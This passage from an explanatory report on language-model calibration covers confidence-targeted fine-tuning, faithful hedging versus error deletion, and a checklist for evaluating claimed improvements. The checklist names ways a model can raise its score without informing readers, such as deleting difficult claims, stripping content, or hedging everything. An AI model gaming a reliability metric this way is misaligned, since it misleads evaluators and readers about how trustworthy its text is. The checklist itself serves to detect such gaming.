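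To fix this, they fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning so that it uses the whole confidence scale. They draw 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average is still 0.6. They then train on equal numbers of answers for each target, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1. The model learns only the confidence from wrong answers, so it isn't trained to reproduce faulty reasoning.

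Wang and colleagues report that this step improved calibration and discrimination for five kinds of calibration reward, across 16 sets of mathematical and general reasoning questions, while accuracy stayed similar. Their diagnosis is convincing because it explains the earlier failure, but independent teams have not yet tested the remedy on the kind of text this report concerns. In the training, software could check each answer against a key, but a biography has no key, so someone would have to check its claims before a reward could be calculated. Steering a model along its internal directions needs no such reward when it is applied, though tests of this method also used short answers.

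### Faithful doubt or fewer errors

All these methods leave some errors. In their 2026 position paper on metacognition, Yona, Geva and Matias argue that developers should aim for faithful uncertainty instead of eliminating every error. A model can't fully separate what it knows from what it doesn't, so it could avoid all errors only by withholding many correct answers. A hedged answer gives readers the information and lets them know it may be wrong.

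Deleting a model's least confident claims to eliminate errors can also delete most of its true ones. Suppose that 75% of a model's claims are right and that its confidence separates right claims from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.80, which is within the range that the position paper considers typical for factual questions. If the confidence scores of right and wrong claims follow bell curves of the same width, deleting the least confident claims until 95% of the rest are right would leave only about a third of the true ones. Reaching 99% would leave about 2% of them.

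The main objection to faithful hedging is that it doesn't help when a model has high confidence in a wrong answer, as with the date of Vestergren's chart. Huang and colleagues found that such errors often recur when the same question is asked repeatedly, so even perfectly faithful hedging would give readers no warning when they most need it.

No change of wording can reveal a doubt that the model doesn't have, so the objection doesn't refute what Yona and colleagues argue about wording. But their argument doesn't show that faithful wording is enough for someone who publishes the text. In the Vestergren paragraph, faithful hedging would correct the sentence about the uncle, but someone would have to check the chart's title page to correct 1904.

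The two approaches can also interfere with each other. An editor who trusts a model's hedges may send only the hedged claims to a fact-checker, and the unhedged 1904 would then be printed without being checked. Anyone who uses hedges to decide what to check should also check a random sample of the unhedged claims.

### A checklist for claimed improvements

A developer who claims that a new prompt or model has solved the problem can usually show a better score. Before accepting the claim, an evaluator should run the old and new versions on the same subjects and make five checks. Each check detects a way of raising the score without giving readers better information.

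1. *Count the true claims that remain, and how specific they are.* A model can look more reliable because it has deleted its difficult claims or emptied them of content. "Vestergren published a chart during her career" is safer than any date and much less useful. Scoring each text against a fixed list of facts will reveal both kinds of loss. The evaluator should give "in 1907" more credit than "in the early 1900s".

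2. *Measure discrimination as well as calibration, within each text.* This catches a model that has moved its confidence scores towards its average accuracy without getting any better at telling right claims from wrong ones. A pooled AUROC can hide that failure, so the evaluator should calculate it for each biography.

3. *Test unfamiliar subjects.* These should include obscure people and at least one field that played no part in the training or in the choice of prompt. This check catches improvements that depend on the original questions.

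4. *Check that hedges vary with doubt.* A model that puts "probably" in front of everything can look like a success by its cMFG, but a plot of decisiveness against intrinsic confidence will expose it. It also helps to count the well-supported claims that have gained a hedge. "Vestergren probably joined the office in 1894" is a step backwards, because the staff register settles the matter. Repeating the plot with evidential support in place of intrinsic confidence will show whether the hedges follow the evidence too.

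5. *Measure what readers believe.* An automated judge may give a hedge the intended score while readers skip over it, or take "It is impossible that she published it in 1910" as a correction of somebody else's mistake. A reader test will show this, and will also catch wording that makes people equally wary of true and false claims. A successful revision would lower belief in 1904 and leave belief in 1894 where it was.
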